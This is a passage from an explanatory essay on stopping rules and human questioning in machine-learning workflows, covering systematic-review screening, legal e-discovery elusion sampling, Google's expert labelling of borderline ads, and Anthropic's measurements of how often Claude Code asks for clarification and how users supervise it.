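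Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, screened papers for lists of AI risks. They planned to stop only after reading more than 10% of the records and at least twice the estimated number of relevant ones, seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row, and finding four key papers they already knew. The screening met the first three conditions while one key paper was still several thousand places down the ranking. The researchers attributed this to a bug and switched to another type of classifier, which put the paper among its first two suggestions. They eventually left 9,343 of 17,288 records unread. If they had not already known about that paper, they could not have told from the first classifier's questions that it was missing.

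In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), Fletcher and Stevenson compared several more careful stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. Under one rule, people read random records until they find three relevant ones, then switch to ordinary active learning and stop once the learner has brought up all three. This rule found 99.9% of the relevant studies on average and spared people 49% of the reading. Another rule, which stops when the rate of new finds drops sharply, found 91% and spared them 75%.

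Fletcher and Stevenson's rule stops the reading when the studies read so far show with 95% confidence whether a test is good enough, regardless of recall. In deciding whether a test detects at least 75% of cases of a disease, the rule saved people 74% of the reading, and the conclusion matched that from the full evidence 93% of the time. The rule based on the rate of new finds did slightly better, saving 75% of the reading and matching 98% of the time. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule was better at identifying when the evidence was inconclusive and people should keep reading.

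Their decision-theoretic paper compares the value of reading on with its cost, much as a learner can weigh the value of an answer. People continue only while

ρ × V > c,

where ρ is the chance that the next document provides useful evidence, V is what it would be worth to know the truth before deciding, and c is the cost of reading one document. With invented numbers, if knowing the truth is worth £2,000 and a document costs £5 to read, people should stop when ρ falls below 0.25%. A patent examiner can stop much sooner if a single document shows that an invention is not new. However, the estimate of ρ depends on the ranking, so a classifier that is confident and wrong about spreadsheets will end the search too soon.

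### Sampling what nobody read

A random sample of the unread documents does not depend on the ranking. Suppose a legal team has 500,000 documents, reads 20,000 and finds 4,500 relevant ones. It then draws 1,500 at random from the 480,000 it has not read, and 3 of them are relevant. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile *elusion*. Here it is about 0.2%, which suggests the team missed about 960. Its estimated recall is 4,500 / (4,500 + 960), or 82%.

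Three documents are a weak basis for that figure. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, so the team may have missed between 200 and 2,800 documents, and its recall may be between 62% and 96%. A sample four times as large with the same rate would narrow the interval for recall to between 73% and 90%, but the team would have to read 6,000 documents for the test alone, nearly a third as many as in the whole review. Even if the first sample had contained no relevant documents, up to 960 could still be in the pile.

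The sample can also show what kind of document the classifier misses. If all three missed documents were spreadsheets, the team would have good reason to search spreadsheets separately. The sample is less useful for catching readers' mistakes. Someone who does not realise that a code name refers to the disputed deal will wrongly reject documents that use it in both the main review and the sample, so the estimate of recall will be too high.

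The opposing party sees much less than the team does. It receives the relevant documents that are not legally privileged. It may also know how the search began, since opponents wrote or negotiated the opening keywords in Cormack and Grossman's real cases. It does not normally see the rejected documents, so it cannot check the answers that trained the classifier. Some lawyers have proposed that a committee from both sides review the training documents. Cormack and Grossman think worries about the accuracy of the training labels are overstated, because their method did well with one fallible reader.

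According to an article in the Ediscovery Bulletin (2016), terms such as "elusion" have put many lawyers off technology-assisted review, and none of these terms applies to continuous active learning. The method can run without an elusion test, but the opposing party and a court judging whether the search was reasonable still need some estimate of what it missed.

### Hours saved on a whole project

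The Norwegian Institute of Public Health recorded the hours its staff spent on entire reviews, so its records can be used to check whether easier screening shortens the whole job. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 of these reviews. Those that used machine learning as recommended took an average of 667 hours of work, compared with 291 for those that used none, although the institute had earlier reported that machine learning tools cut screening time by 60% to 90%. Both groups took about the same time to finish, at 27.6 and 28.2 weeks respectively.

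The tools probably did not double the work. Staff chose when to use them, and Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without them were simpler, more urgent or less rigorous. After adjustment, the data were consistent with anything from a 64% reduction in hours to a 38-fold increase. Workplace records often have this problem even when they include a comparison group, because nobody assigns the projects at random.

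Some of the institute's reviewers also kept reading after relevant studies had stopped appearing, and went through thousands of records that were probably irrelevant. The people who taught Simon similarly kept teaching after the robot had learned. The reviewers' caution is understandable because the stopping rules are so unreliable, but it uses up the time that active learning was meant to save.

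### Borderline advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google chooses which ads to show the experts who label ads that may break its policies. A language model first labels a large set of ads as, for example, clickbait or harmless, using only a written description. A program then groups the ads under each label into clusters of similar ads. Where clusters with different labels overlap, the model may be confusing the two labels. The program finds the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels in these areas and sends them to the experts. If there are too many pairs, it gives priority to those that cover more of the range of ads. Google uses some of the experts' labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it, and repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with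 each other, or stops improving.

Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). If two people agree on 90% of ads and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. The table compares models trained on expert answers with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The models trained on expert answers used about 400 labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, plus 250 and 150, respectively, for testing.

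| Who agrees with the experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved substantially with a few hundred labels, and the smaller one did as well as before with far less data. However, the experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them. About 40% of the chosen ads broke the policy, compared with 5% of those the crowd labelled. Without a model trained on experts' labels for random ads, nobody can tell how much the questions contributed. Label quality clearly mattered, since Krause and Chang found that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when labellers agree at a kappa above 0.8. The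 title's 10,000-fold reduction in training data refers to larger models in Google's own systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments, the reduction was between 250-fold and 400-fold.

The experts' answers also let Google regularly measure how far the model is from their judgment, and every model stopped improving well short of it. But the test ads come from the same borderline pairs as the training ads. If the model confidently labels a new kind of clickbait as harmless, those ads may fall in no overlapping cluster. The experts would then never see them, and the test score would not reflect the error. The experts can correct individual labels, but Krause and Chang describe no role for them in deciding whether to deploy a model.

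### Coding agents that stop to ask

Coding agents ask software developers questions during a task, and the answers need not train the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller.

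Many of the stops reveal something about what the agent is unsure of. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It also stopped for more practical reasons, such as to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), request passwords or other access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked (32%). Some of these interruptions came when the agent should have asked a question but didn't, so a developer looking for blind spots could learn more from them than from the agent's questions.

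Claude Code's users have more power to stop it than most people who answer a system's questions. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to edit files or run commands, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. Users can also switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

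Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, and so has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. The data also cannot show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption.

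The company's data on software that other firms build with its models suggest that people supervise harder tasks less. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It judged 0.8% of the nearly one million actions in the sample, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

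Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments. The study did not compare the questions with the agent's mistakes, so an agent that asked at random, but more often on long tasks, could have produced a similar pattern. The study also did not include a version of the agent that never asked. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models, better software and more experienced users could all have contributed.

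Anthropic has since examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Few outsiders could collect this much data, so the public depends on what the company chooses to measure and publish. The same is true of Google's advertising system. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the opponent gains from exposing a bad search.

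The most serious gap in the coding records is unnoticed mistakes. If the agent guesses wrongly instead of asking and the user accepts the result, the session looks like a success. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading customers' sessions to check. A firm that uses the agent could have an engineer examine a random sample of its finished work on which the agent asked no questions, just as lawyers sample documents they haven't read.
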